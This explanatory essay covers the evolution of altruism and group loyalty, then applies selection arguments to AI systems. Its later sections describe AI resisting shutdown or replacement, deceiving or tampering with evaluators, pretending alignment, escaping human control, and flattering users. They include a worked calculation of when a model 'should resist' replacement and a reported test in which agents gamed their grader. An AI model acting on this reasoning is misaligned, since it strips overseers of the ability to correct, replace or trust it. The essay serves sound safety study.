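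These hens were half-sisters, so the experiment can't separate the effect of selecting groups from the effect of housing relatives together. Muir and colleagues later tested the effect of housing relatives together on its own, using Japanese quail, which are also aggressive. They kept 16 birds to a cage, with half-siblings together in one line and birds from different families together in the other. In both lines they bred individual birds selected for higher weight at 43 days, counting dead birds as weighing nothing. The statistical method they used for both lines estimates a bird's genetic value partly from how its relatives did, so when relatives shared a cage, the estimate also reflected how the cage did.

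Over 17 rounds of selection, the quail housed with relatives gained 1.30 grams per round, while the others gained 0.13. The quail housed with relatives also had a lower death rate, at 6.6 percent compared with 8.5 percent. A quail that attacked its cage-mates in these groups harmed birds likely to carry the same genes, which lowered its family's chances of being selected.

Relatedness matters less if the breeder keeps or discards entire groups. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, a review of livestock breeding, describes experiments in which Michael Wade put flour beetles into groups at random and selected groups for larger or smaller populations. Population size responded to group selection in both directions, but not to individual selection. When every member of a chosen group breeds, a beetle gains nothing by doing better than its companions, which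 removes the advantage that selfish members have in Sober and Wilson's table.

Muir selected for survival and egg production, and a hen can contribute to both by being less inclined to peck, so the results don't show that hens came to care about their cagemates. Selection on groups can make animals safe to live with by weakening a harmful drive, without adding any loyalty.

### Loyalty and hostility to outsiders

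Human loyalty often comes with hostility to other groups. In an experiment in Papua New Guinea, people gave more to members of their own language group. They could also pay to punish someone who had been ungenerous to a member of their group, and they punished outsiders more heavily. In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, Choi and Bowles (2007) use this as an example of "parochial altruism", hostility to outsiders that harms the individual and benefits the group. Altruism and hostility each seem to put an individual at a disadvantage, but the paper's computer simulations suggest that the two could have evolved together through war.

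The simulated population has 20 groups of 26 adults. One gene makes a person altruistic or selfish, and another makes a person parochial, meaning hostile to outsiders, or tolerant. An altruist gives up 0.01 to produce 0.02 for the whole group, of which less than 0.001 comes back to him. Tolerant people gain from peaceful dealings with tolerant members of other groups, and parochial people do not. Only people who are both parochial and altruistic will fight. Everybody starts out tolerant and selfish, and the other types appear by mutation, according to the separate description of the program, *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*.

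In each generation, every group meets another. The meeting is more likely to be hostile when more of the people are parochial. A hostile meeting turns into war with a probability equal to the difference between the two groups' shares of fighters. Suppose 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other are fighters. A hostile meeting between them then leads to war with probability 0.2. In that war, the stronger side wins with probability 0.6, and otherwise there is a draw. About 14 percent of the fighters on both sides die in either case. If the stronger side wins, half of the losing group's survivors also die, and the winners' children settle on the losers' land.

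Over many thousands of generations, the population spends most of its time in either a peaceful or a warlike condition. In the peaceful condition, about 4 percent of people are parochial altruists and about a quarter of meetings are hostile. In the warlike one, two-thirds are parochial altruists and three-quarters of meetings are hostile. The switch from peaceful to warlike can take fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. In the warlike condition, 3.6 percent of the population die in war each generation. That is less than a third of one estimate for early humans based on archaeology and studies of foraging peoples, so the result doesn't depend on an implausible amount of killing.

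War makes the benefits of parochial altruism go disproportionately to other parochial altruists, people who make sacrifices for their own group and are hostile to outsiders. Evenly matched groups avoid fighting, so groups with many parochial altruists mostly fight groups with fewer, and when they win, many of those who share the gains are parochial altruists too. Hostility only loses a group its trade if it has no altruists to fight, and altruists need the conquests that hostility leads to in order to make up for what they sacrifice. Larger groups and more migration both weaken the effect, because they make the groups more alike.

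Critics of this kind of model argue that its fighters may be less altruistic than they look, because they share in the spoils of victory. They also argue that its assumptions about conflict make group members more closely related, in which case ordinary kin selection may partly explain their altruism. Choi and Bowles had considered both points. In their simulations, the added risk of death far outweighs a fighter's own share of the benefits. They also say that assortment among close kin plays no part, since groups are fairly large, people pair at random within them and a quarter of each generation moves away. But when the winners' children fill the losers' land, the new neighbours come from one group and are more likely to share genes. The process could therefore be called kin selection as well as group selection, as with Sober and Wilson's groups.

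Another objection is that war may not have been the main cause of human cooperation. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* (2022) mentions two rival explanations, that our ancestors needed each other's help to raise children and that they needed it to find food. The paper uses evidence from chimpanzees because their groups compete intensely but do not raise their young cooperatively.

### Genes and culture

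Choi and Bowles argue that genes for altruism or hostility, if they existed, could have spread in this way, but they do not claim to have found any. They also note that teaching and experience can easily redirect or override human hostility. Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025) report in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* that most scholars now find the genetic reading of the model implausible because of the assumptions it needs. The alternative is to read it as a model of attitudes that people acquire during their lives or learn from their elders.

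Selection between groups can act on customs as well as genes. *Inter-Group Conflict and Cooperation* (2015), a study of sectarian riots in Northern Ireland, describes theories in which customs that help a group in conflict spread as it conquers and absorbs its neighbours. This can happen even if the defeated survive, because they or their children can take up the victors' customs. Migration also reduces differences in customs less than differences in genes, since a woman who moves to another village brings all her genes with her but may adopt the village's customs.

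Böhm and colleagues tested the cultural reading in five studies with 1,121 people. They measured altruism by asking participants to divide money between themselves and a member of their own group, and parochialism by asking them to divide it between a member of their own group and an outsider, with nothing for themselves. Both measures helped predict which supporters of two rival German football clubs, and which American Democrats and Republicans, would pay to benefit their own side at the other's expense. This supports treating altruism and parochialism as separate motives, although the two measures were correlated.

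The model also implies that conflict should make people both more altruistic and more parochial. The researchers compared 61 Nyangatom people living near a violent border in Ethiopia with 50 living several days' walk inland. In the border group, 54 percent had taken part in recent fighting, compared with 16 percent inland. The border group was more generous to other Nyangatom but no more biased against a hostile neighbouring people. By contrast, participants in a study of 236 Americans were more biased against outsiders when they saw sharper conflict between the two groups, but no more generous to their own side.

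In the American result, the same people were more parochial towards some groups than towards others, which is hard to fit to a model in which each person is simply parochial or tolerant. Learning would explain this, and so would an inherited readiness to side with one's group that becomes stronger when a conflict looks serious. The studies can't separate these explanations. They also can't show that conflict caused the differences, because the researchers could not assign people to live near a border. Culture plainly decides much of what people are loyal to, such as which football club they support. It is still unclear how far culture also explains why people form such attachments so readily.

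### Asking "what if everyone did this?"

The models above track behaviour and mostly leave out what the altruist wants. In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2013) let selection act on preferences instead. Members of a large population meet in pairs, and each does what she prefers, given what she expects others to do. Her preferences can be selfish, altruistic, spiteful or almost anything else, and her partner can't see them. Both partners' actions determine her payoff, measured in reproductive success, and preferences that lead to higher payoffs become more common.

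Let π(*x*, *y*) be the payoff to somebody who does *x* when her partner does *y*. Alger and Weibull prove, under some technical conditions, that the preferences which resist invasion by others are those of somebody who maximises

(1 − *k*) π(*x*, *y*) + *k* π(*x*, *x*),

where *k* is the assortment, the extra chance that a carrier of a rare trait has of meeting another carrier. The first part is ordinary self-interest. The second is what she would get if her partner did the same as she does, so it amounts to asking "what if everyone did this?" Alger and Weibull compare it to Immanuel Kant's principle that one should act only on rules one could want everybody to follow.

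To see why these preferences are stable, suppose all residents do *x* and a few newcomers do *y*. A newcomer meets another newcomer with probability *k* and a resident with probability 1 − *k*, so her average payoff is (1 − *k*) π(*y*, *x*) + *k* π(*y*, *y*). Residents choose the action that maximises this same quantity, so a newcomer who acts differently can at most do equally well.

In a simple helping game, each player can help (*x* = 1) or not (*x* = 0). Helping costs *c* and gives the partner *b*, so π(*x*, *y*) = *by* − *cx*. Putting this into the formula gives

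(1 − *k*)*by* + (*kb* − *c*)*x*.

Only the second term depends on what the player does, so she helps if *kb* > *c*. This is Hamilton's rule with assortment in place of relatedness. For siblings, *k* is one half, so she helps when the benefit is 3 and the cost is 1, as the brother did earlier.

Assortment can arise without kinship. Alger and Weibull imagine a teacher who changes the business ethics of 40 students in a class of 100. If graduates find half of their business partners among their classmates, *k* is ½ × 39/99, or about 0.2. The new ethic could then persist only if it required people to give up no more than a fifth of what their partners gained.

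A person who cared about her partner's payoff, with weight *k*, would also help when *kb* > *c*. She would act just like somebody who asks what would happen if everyone did the same, so selection in this game can't favor one over the other. The two can act differently in other games. Suppose two people each choose A or B and get nothing if they choose alike. If they choose differently, the one who chose A gets 2 and the other gets 1. In a country where everybody chooses A, an altruistic visitor would choose B, which gives her host 2. A selfish visitor would also choose B, to get 1 for herself. A visitor who cared only about what would be best if everyone did it would toss a coin, because two people who both toss coins do better on average than two who both choose A or both choose B. Her host would then get 2 only half the time, which is worse for him than hosting the selfish visitor.

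Purely selfish preferences are stable in the model when *k* is zero, meaning that people with a new trait are no more likely than anyone else to meet others who have it. They are also stable when nobody's choice affects anyone else, as when an animal decides alone whether to drink. Even if *k* is above zero, selfish preferences can survive as long as a little concern for others would not change what anybody does. In one of Alger and Weibull's examples, two people get 5 each if both cooperate and 3 each if both refuse. If only one cooperates, that person gets 2 and the other gets 7. When *k* is less than a quarter, people with the mixed preferences refuse just as egoists do, so selection favors neither.

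When *k* is high enough to change behaviour, egoists lose out to people with mixed preferences. If *k* were 1, self-interest would drop out of the formula, and a person would help whenever the recipient gained more than the helper lost. Identical twins come close to this, but they are probably too rare for selection to have given them special motives. Most human relationships have a *k* between 0 and 1. Alger and Weibull expect the same person to behave quite morally in her family, where assortment is high, and quite selfishly in a large anonymous market.

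These results depend on people being unable to see each other's preferences or choose their partners. If they could, a reputation for generosity or for taking revenge might be an advantage even without assortment, and selection could favour other motives. The results also depend on whether people can tell which group a partner belongs to. If they can, and new traits arise in one group at a time, the model predicts some moral concern within the group and indifference to outsiders. Hostility to outsiders would evolve only if groups gained by defeating others, as they do in the wars in Choi and Bowles's model.

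## The view that selection among AI systems will favour selfish ones

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that natural selection will act on AI systems much as it acted on animals, and that selfish systems will usually outcompete the others. His argument doesn't require anything to go wrong in training. If one company builds a scrupulous AI and another builds a ruthless one that earns its owners more, other companies will copy the ruthless one.

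### Lewontin's conditions

*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) quotes the biologist Richard Lewontin's 1970 list of what a population needs for natural selection. Individuals must differ, the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must tend to inherit their parents' success. The list doesn't mention genes, and Hendrycks expects AI systems to meet all three conditions, which he calls variation, differential fitness and retention.

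Companies, armies and private users want AI agents for different kinds of work, so the agents will vary. Retention requires only that each version resemble the one before. Even a developer that trains a new model from scratch will reuse much of the old design, data and training tasks. Hendrycks compares this to the history of web browsers. People abandoned Internet Explorer for faster and safer browsers, and Microsoft built its replacement on the same technology as Google's Chrome. Chrome's design spread even though browsers don't reproduce biologically.

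He then considers which AI agents people would copy. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law and a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The rival's agent can do everything the law-abiding one can, and can also break the law when that is profitable and safe, so it will tend to earn more. Human oversight may weaken for similar reasons. If an agent has written good advertisements for a year without correction, checking its work looks like a waste of money. In a war, a government might accept a 10 percent chance of losing control of its weapons if the alternative was certain defeat.

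Hendrycks accepts that selection has also produced altruism, but he expects the same mechanisms to make AIs help each other more than they help people. He argues that an AI has more in common with other AIs than with any human, so kin selection would favour AIs that help other AIs over humans. A group of AIs would gain nothing by including people who slowed it down. AIs might exchange favours with people at first, but would stop once people had nothing to offer. Humans rarely cooperate with ravens, and he thinks very capable AIs would have as little reason to cooperate with humans.

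He thinks this pressure would be strongest if many different AIs changed quickly and competed hard, and that governments could reduce it by agreeing to limit the competition.

### What "selfish" means here

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. Male lions often kill a rival's cubs, which makes the mother ready to mate sooner, but the lions aren't trying to spread their genes. At the level of information, Hendrycks counts even a worker bee that dies defending the hive as selfish, because her relatives there carry many of the same genes. He says that an AI that takes over a job and leaves a worker unemployed is often behaving selfishly in this sense.

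"Selfish" therefore covers an AI that wants to survive, an AI that is loyal to other AIs, and a program that wants nothing but is very hard to uninstall. This broad meaning is fine for asking which systems will become common. But even if Hendrycks is right that selfish AIs will spread, those AIs may not want anything for themselves.

### Training one model and choosing between finished ones

Suppose a chatbot tells its users that it would be sad if the company retired it. During training, gradient descent strengthens this habit only if it raises the chatbot's score. After training, if the habit makes users fond of the chatbot and they protest against its retirement, the company may keep it running and retire a less endearing model instead. This could happen even if the habit had never affected a training score.

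Gradient descent adjusts a single model, whereas here the company chooses between finished ones. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) applies Lewontin's conditions to this kind of choice, treating a whole trained model as the organism. The model reproduces when developers adjust it for a new purpose, train another model on its outputs, or use it to make the next generation.

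Hendrycks's argument is mainly about selection among finished models. His law-abiding agent loses because companies stop using it, which could happen even if its training had gone as planned. He discusses training mostly as a way to resist selection, and doubts that it would be enough. The two processes can also affect each other. For example, if the company trained its next chatbot on conversations with the endearing one, gradient descent would pass the habit on.

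AI systems can also reproduce more literally. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes a small language model that writes out the program needed to build a copy of itself. Over three generations, 14 or 15 of every 20 offspring were exact copies. The rest contained copying errors, all of them fatal. One saved the new model under a name that the surrounding system didn't look for. The researchers then added comments to the program. The model copies these comments, but the computer never runs them. One surviving mutant had "evs." in place of "ever" in a comment, and all 20 of its children inherited the mistake. This meets the inheritance condition in the strict biological sense, although commercial models don't currently spread like this.

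### When helping people pays

In 1863 the writer Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because the machines would depend on them. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, work out when this would be true, using an extended version of the model in which a lineage survives by splitting its behaviour 70 to 30. A lineage here is a family of AI instances that share weights and infrastructure. An instance can use all its resources to multiply, which Lo and Zhao call self-directed behaviour, or it can be "aligned" and use a fraction *c* of them to provide a service to people. In each generation there is a probability *p* that something the whole lineage depends on, such as its power supply, fails. People then restore some of the instances, favouring those that have served them.

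Suppose *p* is 0.05 and *c* is 0.10, people always know which instances have served them, and AIs can't repair themselves. Let *f* be the share of instances that are aligned. In a normal generation the lineage's growth is proportional to 1 − 0.1*f*. After a failure only aligned instances return, so its growth is proportional to *f*. Apart from a constant, its long-run growth rate is

0.05 log *f* + 0.95 log(1 − 0.1*f*),

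which is highest when *f* = *p*/*c* = 0.5.

Over 20 generations with one failure, a lineage that never helps people dies out at the failure. A lineage that helps half the time outgrows one that always helps by a factor of 0.95/0.90 in each normal generation, or about 2.8 over all 19. It recovers only half as well from the failure, but still ends up about 40 percent larger than the lineage that always helps. Selection therefore favours lineages that sometimes help people, though no instance needs to care about people.

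This depends on people restoring the right instances. With the same numbers, selection favours no alignment if people's targeting is less than about 74 percent accurate. It also depends on the AIs still needing people. Even with perfect targeting, alignment disappears once AIs can restore themselves about 53 percent as well as people can. If failures happen once in 50 generations instead of once in 20, it disappears at only about 20 percent.

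As with altruism in animals, selection favours helpful AI systems only if they receive more of the benefit than those that don't help. Making people better off in general isn't enough, because people might use their new wealth to build data centres for every lineage, including the helpful lineage's rivals. People could also reward aligned instances in normal times. If the extra reward that these instances expect makes up for what they lose by helping, selection favours full alignment. Lo and Zhao compare this condition to Hamilton's rule.

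The arrangement could weaken if AIs invest in repairing themselves, or become so numerous that people can restore only a few of them. It could also weaken if people leave it to others to tell good systems from bad, since everyone shares the benefits. Even if some alignment remains, it may be too little for the human population to survive alongside a large and independent AI population.

The half-and-half result also assumes that instances act independently, although copies of one model may well behave alike. If a whole lineage always acted together, it could no longer spread its risks. With the numbers above, selection would favour full alignment as long as the AIs could restore themselves less than about 16 percent as well as people could, and no alignment beyond that point. Selection would still favour alignment only while the AIs depended on people, but the change from helpful to self-directed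 behaviour would be sudden.

### When appearing to help pays more

People can also refuse to deploy systems that behave badly. Lo and Zhao model this as a penalty, the fraction of offspring an instance loses if evaluators judge it to be self-directed. Suppose the evaluators are wrong 10 percent of the time, and growth falls by 10 percent for an instance that really complies, 15 percent for one that only appears aligned, and 20 percent for one that spreads through channels people don't control. The table gives each type's growth relative to a self-directed instance that faces no penalty.

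| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Only appears aligned | Escapes control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

Compliance does best only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 percent. Self-direction is worth the risk when the penalty is lower, and when it is higher, the evaluators' mistakes hurt compliant instances so badly that reliably pretending to comply does better. Lo and Zhao mention a 2026 test at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 AI agents spent much of their activity on understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. Current systems can therefore attempt this kind of evasion, though the test doesn't show that developers copy the systems that evade best.

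*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AIs that design their own successors, while people decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive. That amount is the program's fitness. Animal mutations are usually small, but an AI may design a successor that has little in common with it. Harris therefore represents the possible designs as an endlessly branching tree, on which no lineage returns to an earlier design. Fitness need not rise in this model, since a program's only possible successor might be worse than it is. To rule this out, Harris assumes that every program's chance of producing a "locked" copy, whose descendants are all copies too, is at least some fixed minimum above zero. Good designs then can't disappear by bad luck. If fitness has an upper limit, average fitness approaches the highest level that any reachable design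 can approach.

This is good for people only if the programs that earn the most computing power are also the best for people. Harris considers a case in which a program's fitness is the sum of its real capability and its success at deceiving human judges. Suppose capability can contribute at most 10 and deception at most 3. If average fitness reaches 12.9, deception must contribute an average of at least 2.9, so selection maximises both.

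The result assumes that deception always raises a program's fitness and that deceptive programs are as likely as honest ones to design capable successors. If judges caught most deceivers and cut off their computing power, deception would lower fitness. Harris suggests allocating computing power by performance on objective tasks. Programs might still exploit flaws in the scoring, but they would gain nothing by fooling a person. High average fitness would also offer little reassurance if a single bad program could cause a catastrophe.

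In both models, the harmful traits spread because evaluators can't fully distinguish them from good ones. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher 2026) varies how well evaluators can tell them apart. Each simulated AI holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has two numbers, one for how well it does on an alignment test and one for its real value to the world. AIs that score higher on the test leave more copies. A belief is deceptive if it scores well on the test but does harm. When the two numbers are unrelated, deceptive beliefs are 25 percent of all possible beliefs but 35 percent of those in the final population. When the numbers match perfectly, the final population has no deceptive beliefs.

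In another version, Eicher drew 10 percent of the beliefs from a deceptive cluster, and 32 percent of the final beliefs were deceptive. Some of this increase may come from how Eicher counted deceptive beliefs, because harmful beliefs from the other clusters also counted as deceptive if they scored well.

Improving the evaluators over time reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points, but it also lowered the models' scores, which Eicher thinks would make this approach economically unattractive. Changing the test to target common deceptive beliefs reduced the models' real value when used alone. Combining both measures with random changes to beliefs between generations worked best, reducing the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raising real value while scores stayed about the same. Each belief is only a pair of numbers, so the results concern harmful traits in general, not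 selfishness in particular.

### From selfish behaviour to a wish to survive

Hendrycks expects many AIs to preserve themselves, because a system that is easy to switch off is less likely to be running later. But a system can last without any drive to survive. A bank may keep a forty-year-old payroll program because nobody knows how to replace it. An AI that manages a power grid might be equally hard to remove, whatever its goals.

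A survival drive could even be a disadvantage. In one family of AI models, each version might help to train a better successor and then hand over its work, while in another, each version tries to stay in service. If customers prefer newer and better models, the first family will spread. If selection gave the models in that family any motive, it might resemble a parent's concern for its young more than a wish to stay alive. Hendrycks accepts that selfishness in his sense doesn't always imply self-preservation, because an agent may spread its information best by giving resources to its offspring or by sacrificing itself for others like it.

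He also describes how selection could produce a real desire to spread, a process he calls fitness convergence. Suppose AIs can rewrite their own values. An AI that cares about beauty will spend some of its resources on beauty and lose ground to one that cares only about spreading. If competition is fierce enough, only AIs that care solely about spreading will remain.

Selection for selfish AIs requires competition so close that even a small distraction puts an AI at a disadvantage, and AIs that change their values without anyone stopping them. Even then, an AI that cared about beauty might realise that it had to devote everything to spreading until it won. Until then, it would behave just like an AI that valued spreading for its own sake, so selection wouldn't favour either over the other.

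### Who controls each condition today

Developers currently influence all of Lewontin's conditions. They design many of the differences between models, whereas genetic mutations are random. A few companies make the leading models, so one company's decision may matter more than a slight difference in fitness. Customers also add variation when they adapt a model to their own needs.

Developers can also interfere with inheritance. If they discover that a model flatters its users, they can remove flattering conversations from the next model's training data. But they can only do this for traits they notice, and AI systems that help write code or training data may pass on unnoticed ones.

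Which AI models succeed depends on which ones companies keep developing and customers use. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls this selection for usefulness and concludes that it makes AIs the opposite of selfish, a reply similar to the comparison with domesticated animals. Hendrycks would answer that appearing useful also helps a system spread, and that a company that rejects a profitable but ruthless system may lose business to one that accepts it. Competition between companies would then shape their AIs through the choices people make. Rules that applied to every company would reduce this pressure, but one company's good intentions might not.

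As AIs take over more of the design work, people lose direct control of variation and inheritance. In Harris's model, people can decide whether to run a successor that an AI proposes, but not what the AI proposes. They must therefore rely on judging finished systems, so mistakes in evaluation matter more.

If people also lost control over which systems spread, earlier efforts at alignment might not last. Lo and Zhao consider a case in which helping people reduces an AI's growth by 5 percent, failures are rare, and people restore helpful and unhelpful AIs alike. Over 50 AI generations, equal to one human generation in their model, the ratio of fully aligned instances to self-directed ones would fall to about 8 percent of its starting value.

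## The view that training produces unpredictable goals and self-preservation follows as a means

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also use evolution to argue that advanced AI will be dangerous, but they don't expect it to be selfish in the way animals are. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that training will give AI systems strange goals that nobody chose. These goals may have nothing to do with the AI itself, but it would still have a reason to protect itself, because it couldn't pursue them if somebody switched it off.

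### Why training for one thing can produce a desire for another

*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to the book's fourth chapter, starts with the example of squirrels, which had to survive the winter long before any brain could connect winter, hunger and mating. They therefore evolved an urge to hide nuts rather than a plan for having descendants. Humans also evolved their urges before they could understand what the urges were for, and kept them once they could.

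Yudkowsky and Soares think that gradient descent similarly strengthens whatever most easily improves the score. Their example is flattery. People often gave higher ratings to chatbots that flattered them, and some chatbots now seem to have something like an urge to flatter, even when a user is losing touch with reality. The developers wanted the chatbots to help people, but a chatbot could receive the same ratings by getting people to say it had helped.

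The argument draws on *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, which explains why this can happen under any training that looks only at results. Suppose developers reward a model for reaching the door of a maze, and every door in training is red. The model could learn to look for doors or to look for red things. Nobody can tell which until it enters a maze with a blue door and a red chair. In symbols, training chooses weights θ to maximise

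*O*<sub>base</sub>(π<sub>θ</sub>),

where π<sub>θ</sub> is the behaviour that best serves the model's own goal, *O*<sub>mesa</sub>. That goal affects the score only through the behaviour, so any two goals that lead to the same behaviour score equally well.

A model may even score better in training with the wrong goal than with the right one, much as an animal does better with inborn likes and dislikes than with only a desire for offspring. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly reduces its chances of reproducing twenty years later. The paper suggests that such shortcuts help more as tasks become more complex.

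Two of the paper's imaginary cleaning robots show how varied the resulting goals could be. One wants to have swept a dusty floor as many times as possible, so it will scatter the dust again if it gets the chance. The other wants less stuff to exist, and cleans only because it wrongly believes the dirt it removes is gone forever. Both keep the floor clean during training, although the first robot's goal is self-regarding and the second's is impersonal.

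### Mismatch without selfishness

Yudkowsky and Soares therefore predict that what AI systems want will differ from what developers reward. They don't predict that these systems will want what humans want, or that they will hate people. Soares told the Clearer Thinking podcast that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die as a side effect.

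Group loyalty is no more likely on this view than any other odd motive. Bostrom includes it among the things an artificial mind "need not care intrinsically about".

The human desire to survive is part of the mismatch between what evolution selected for and what people want. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky writes that a grandmother who wanted only inclusive fitness would look after her grandchildren until she became so ill that she used more of the family's resources than she contributed, and would then kill herself. Real grandmothers want to live partly because, for most of their ancestors' lives, staying alive was correlated with leaving descendants. In ordinary training, a model seldom raises its score by keeping itself running. If it ends up wanting things that were correlated with a high score, its own survival isn't obviously one of them.

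### Staying on to finish the job

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the argument that AIs will protect themselves as a means to their other goals. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk about that paper, he imagines a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It resists being unplugged, copies itself onto other machines, takes resources and guards its goal against change, because these actions help it play more chess.

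Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", but Bostrom thinks the word is misleading because it suggests that the agent feels an urge. Most people, for example, file their tax returns because trouble with the authorities would interfere with almost anything else they wanted to do, but we wouldn't say they have a drive to file them.

The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton blurred this distinction when he said of chatbots, "They want to survive like we do." In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), he explained the remark by saying that an intelligent agent able to form subgoals will realise that it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it, which would make survival a means to those goals.

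A small calculation shows how much the difference matters. Suppose developers plan to replace a model that wants only for malaria to disappear. If it lets them, malaria will disappear with probability *r*. If it resists, it stays on with probability *q* and then gets rid of malaria with probability *s*. If it tries to resist and fails, its developers become wary of its whole line of work, and the chance drops to *f*. Resisting serves its goal only if

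*qs* + (1 − *q*)*f* > *r*.

If *s* is 0.9, *f* is 0.1 and *r* is 0.5, the model should resist only if it is more than 50 percent likely to succeed. If its replacement is better at the job, so that *r* is 0.95, it should not resist even if it is certain to succeed. If the model also values its own survival by an amount *v*, it resists when *q*(*s* + *v*) + (1 − *q*)*f* > *r*. With *v* at 0.3 and *q* at 0.8, the left side is 0.98, which is greater than 0.95, so the model resists even the better replacement.

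An experimenter could therefore tell these motives apart by changing what the model's survival would achieve. The table also includes a model that wants to be the one who gets rid of malaria.

| Situation | Wants malaria gone | Wants to be the one who ends malaria | Wants to survive for its own sake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A better replacement with the same goal is ready | Accepts shutdown | Resists | Resists |
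| Malaria is gone for good | Accepts shutdown | Accepts shutdown | Resists |
| It can keep running if developers may change its goal | Refuses the change | Refuses the change | Accepts the change |

The experiment works only if the model believes what the experimenter tells it. A model that wants malaria gone will still resist being replaced if it suspects that its replacement will have a different goal, and after the last case of malaria it might want to keep running to check for new ones. The last row also has exceptions. Bostrom notes that an agent might deliberately change its own goals to win others' trust, for example by coming to value keeping its promises for its own sake. Resistance to shutdown alone is therefore weak evidence of which motive a model has.

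### Whether humans really failed

The case for mismatch assumes that selection shaped humans for inclusive fitness and that humans ended up wanting something else. One objection is that fitness only measures how strongly selection favours a trait, and is not a further trait that organisms can acquire. When factory smoke blackened the trees of industrial England, selection favoured dark peppered moths, which hid from birds better than light ones, and they became common. Light moths took over again when the air cleared.

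*The Standard Analogy*, an imaginary conversation between an optimist named Simplicia and a pessimist named Doomimir, applies the same reasoning to people. A farmer who breeds from the cows that give the most milk is breeding for milk, not for calves, even though those cows also leave the most calves. In the same way, Simplicia says, selection shaped humans to mate, hunt, find allies and avoid disease, and they still want to do these things. Most also still want children. People have long weighed children against other concerns. Foragers and farmers limited their families well before modern contraception, sometimes by killing newborns. If people have kept the motives that selection gave them, an AI trained steadily towards one thing might keep its motive even more reliably.

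Defenders of the comparison can reply that the moths' colour didn't change at random. Each change helped them survive and reproduce, so natural selection explains both. Reinforcement learning also favours different tactics at different times. A program learning to play Go against copies of itself may win with a trick until the copies learn to counter it, even though the reward for winning never changes. An old motive can also lead to new behaviour. People have always feared disease, but only recently could that fear lead them to eradicate smallpox.

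The objection weakens the claim that a more intelligent creature will abandon the motives it started with. It is less reassuring about AI, because developers may not know which motive they have strengthened. If a chatbot learned to want approval and kept wanting it as it became more capable, its developers would have a serious problem even though its motive hadn't changed.

Simplicia also thinks that aliens watching early humans could have foreseen that their descendants would care about sex, sugar and fun. Doomimir agrees that competent aliens could have. He adds that they could also foresee what today's language models will come to care about, and lists three things that humans have no words for. If Simplicia is right, the human case supports only the claim that predicting what such a process produces requires knowing more than what it rewarded, not the claim that its products are unpredictable.

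Selection also shaped humans fairly well by one measure. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* counts copies of human genes and concludes that humans are enormously successful. There are billions more people now than when everyone foraged. But this shows only that human motives have helped spread human genes so far, and most of the growth came from food and medicine that people wanted for reasons other than spreading their genes.

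### Whether direct evidence makes the comparison unnecessary

*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a 2026 essay, objects that evolution isn't a person and has no goal for humans to betray. The essay concedes that treating fitness as something like a training score answers this objection. A harder problem to fix is that selection acts on inherited traits and doesn't build each adult brain. A genome would have to make people want something as abstract as fitness whatever their upbringing, and perhaps no genome of reasonable size could. Training has an easier task because it adjusts the network itself, so selection's failure is weak evidence that training will fail too.

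The essay also argues that the comparison with evolution is out of date, because researchers can now train models and see how they behave in unfamiliar situations. In 2005, the comparison may have been a reasonable basis for guessing how AI systems would turn out. Similarly, knowing that most wars kill fewer than a million people helps when guessing about a future war, but it would be absurd to estimate the deaths in the war between Russia and Ukraine this way, because there is direct evidence about that war.

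One commenter replies that the argument for mismatch never depended on evolution. If people know only that a complicated system scores well, they don't know how it gets its score, so they can't confidently predict what it will do elsewhere. On this view, evolution is one illustration among several. In their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares similarly expect complications from any method of growing a superintelligence, including methods with no parallel in biology.

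They could also reply that the direct evidence comes from the wrong systems. Doomimir points out that early humans would have seemed to be doing a good job of spreading their genes, because they lacked the technology to do otherwise. A model that behaves well today may likewise lack the options that would reveal its goals. This is a fair warning, but if today's models are too different from a superintelligence for their good behaviour to count for much, Yudkowsky and Soares can't conclude much from bad behaviour such as flattery either.

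### Doubts about survival as a means

An AI with unintended goals might still be easy to switch off. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, writing for Human Progress, points out that no chess program resists being unplugged just before it delivers checkmate. Its "goal" exists only within the game. He argues that developers should give every AI similarly limited goals, which it pursues only while it is running and always subject to further instructions. They could also set its reward to zero whenever it resists shutdown. He suspects that people expect AI to have broader goals because the only goal-directed agents they used to know had evolved.

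Boudry is right that intelligence alone doesn't give a system a reason to survive. The system also needs a goal that extends into the future and the ability to represent its own shutdown as an obstacle to that goal. An ordinary chess program represents only the board, whereas Omohundro's robot can represent being unplugged. An AI agent that manages a company's computers for a week is more like the robot. The proposal to write limits into the goal assumes that developers get the goal they ask for, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny. A model that loses its reward whenever it resists shutdown might learn to be indifferent to shutdown, or it might learn not to resist when resistance would fail.

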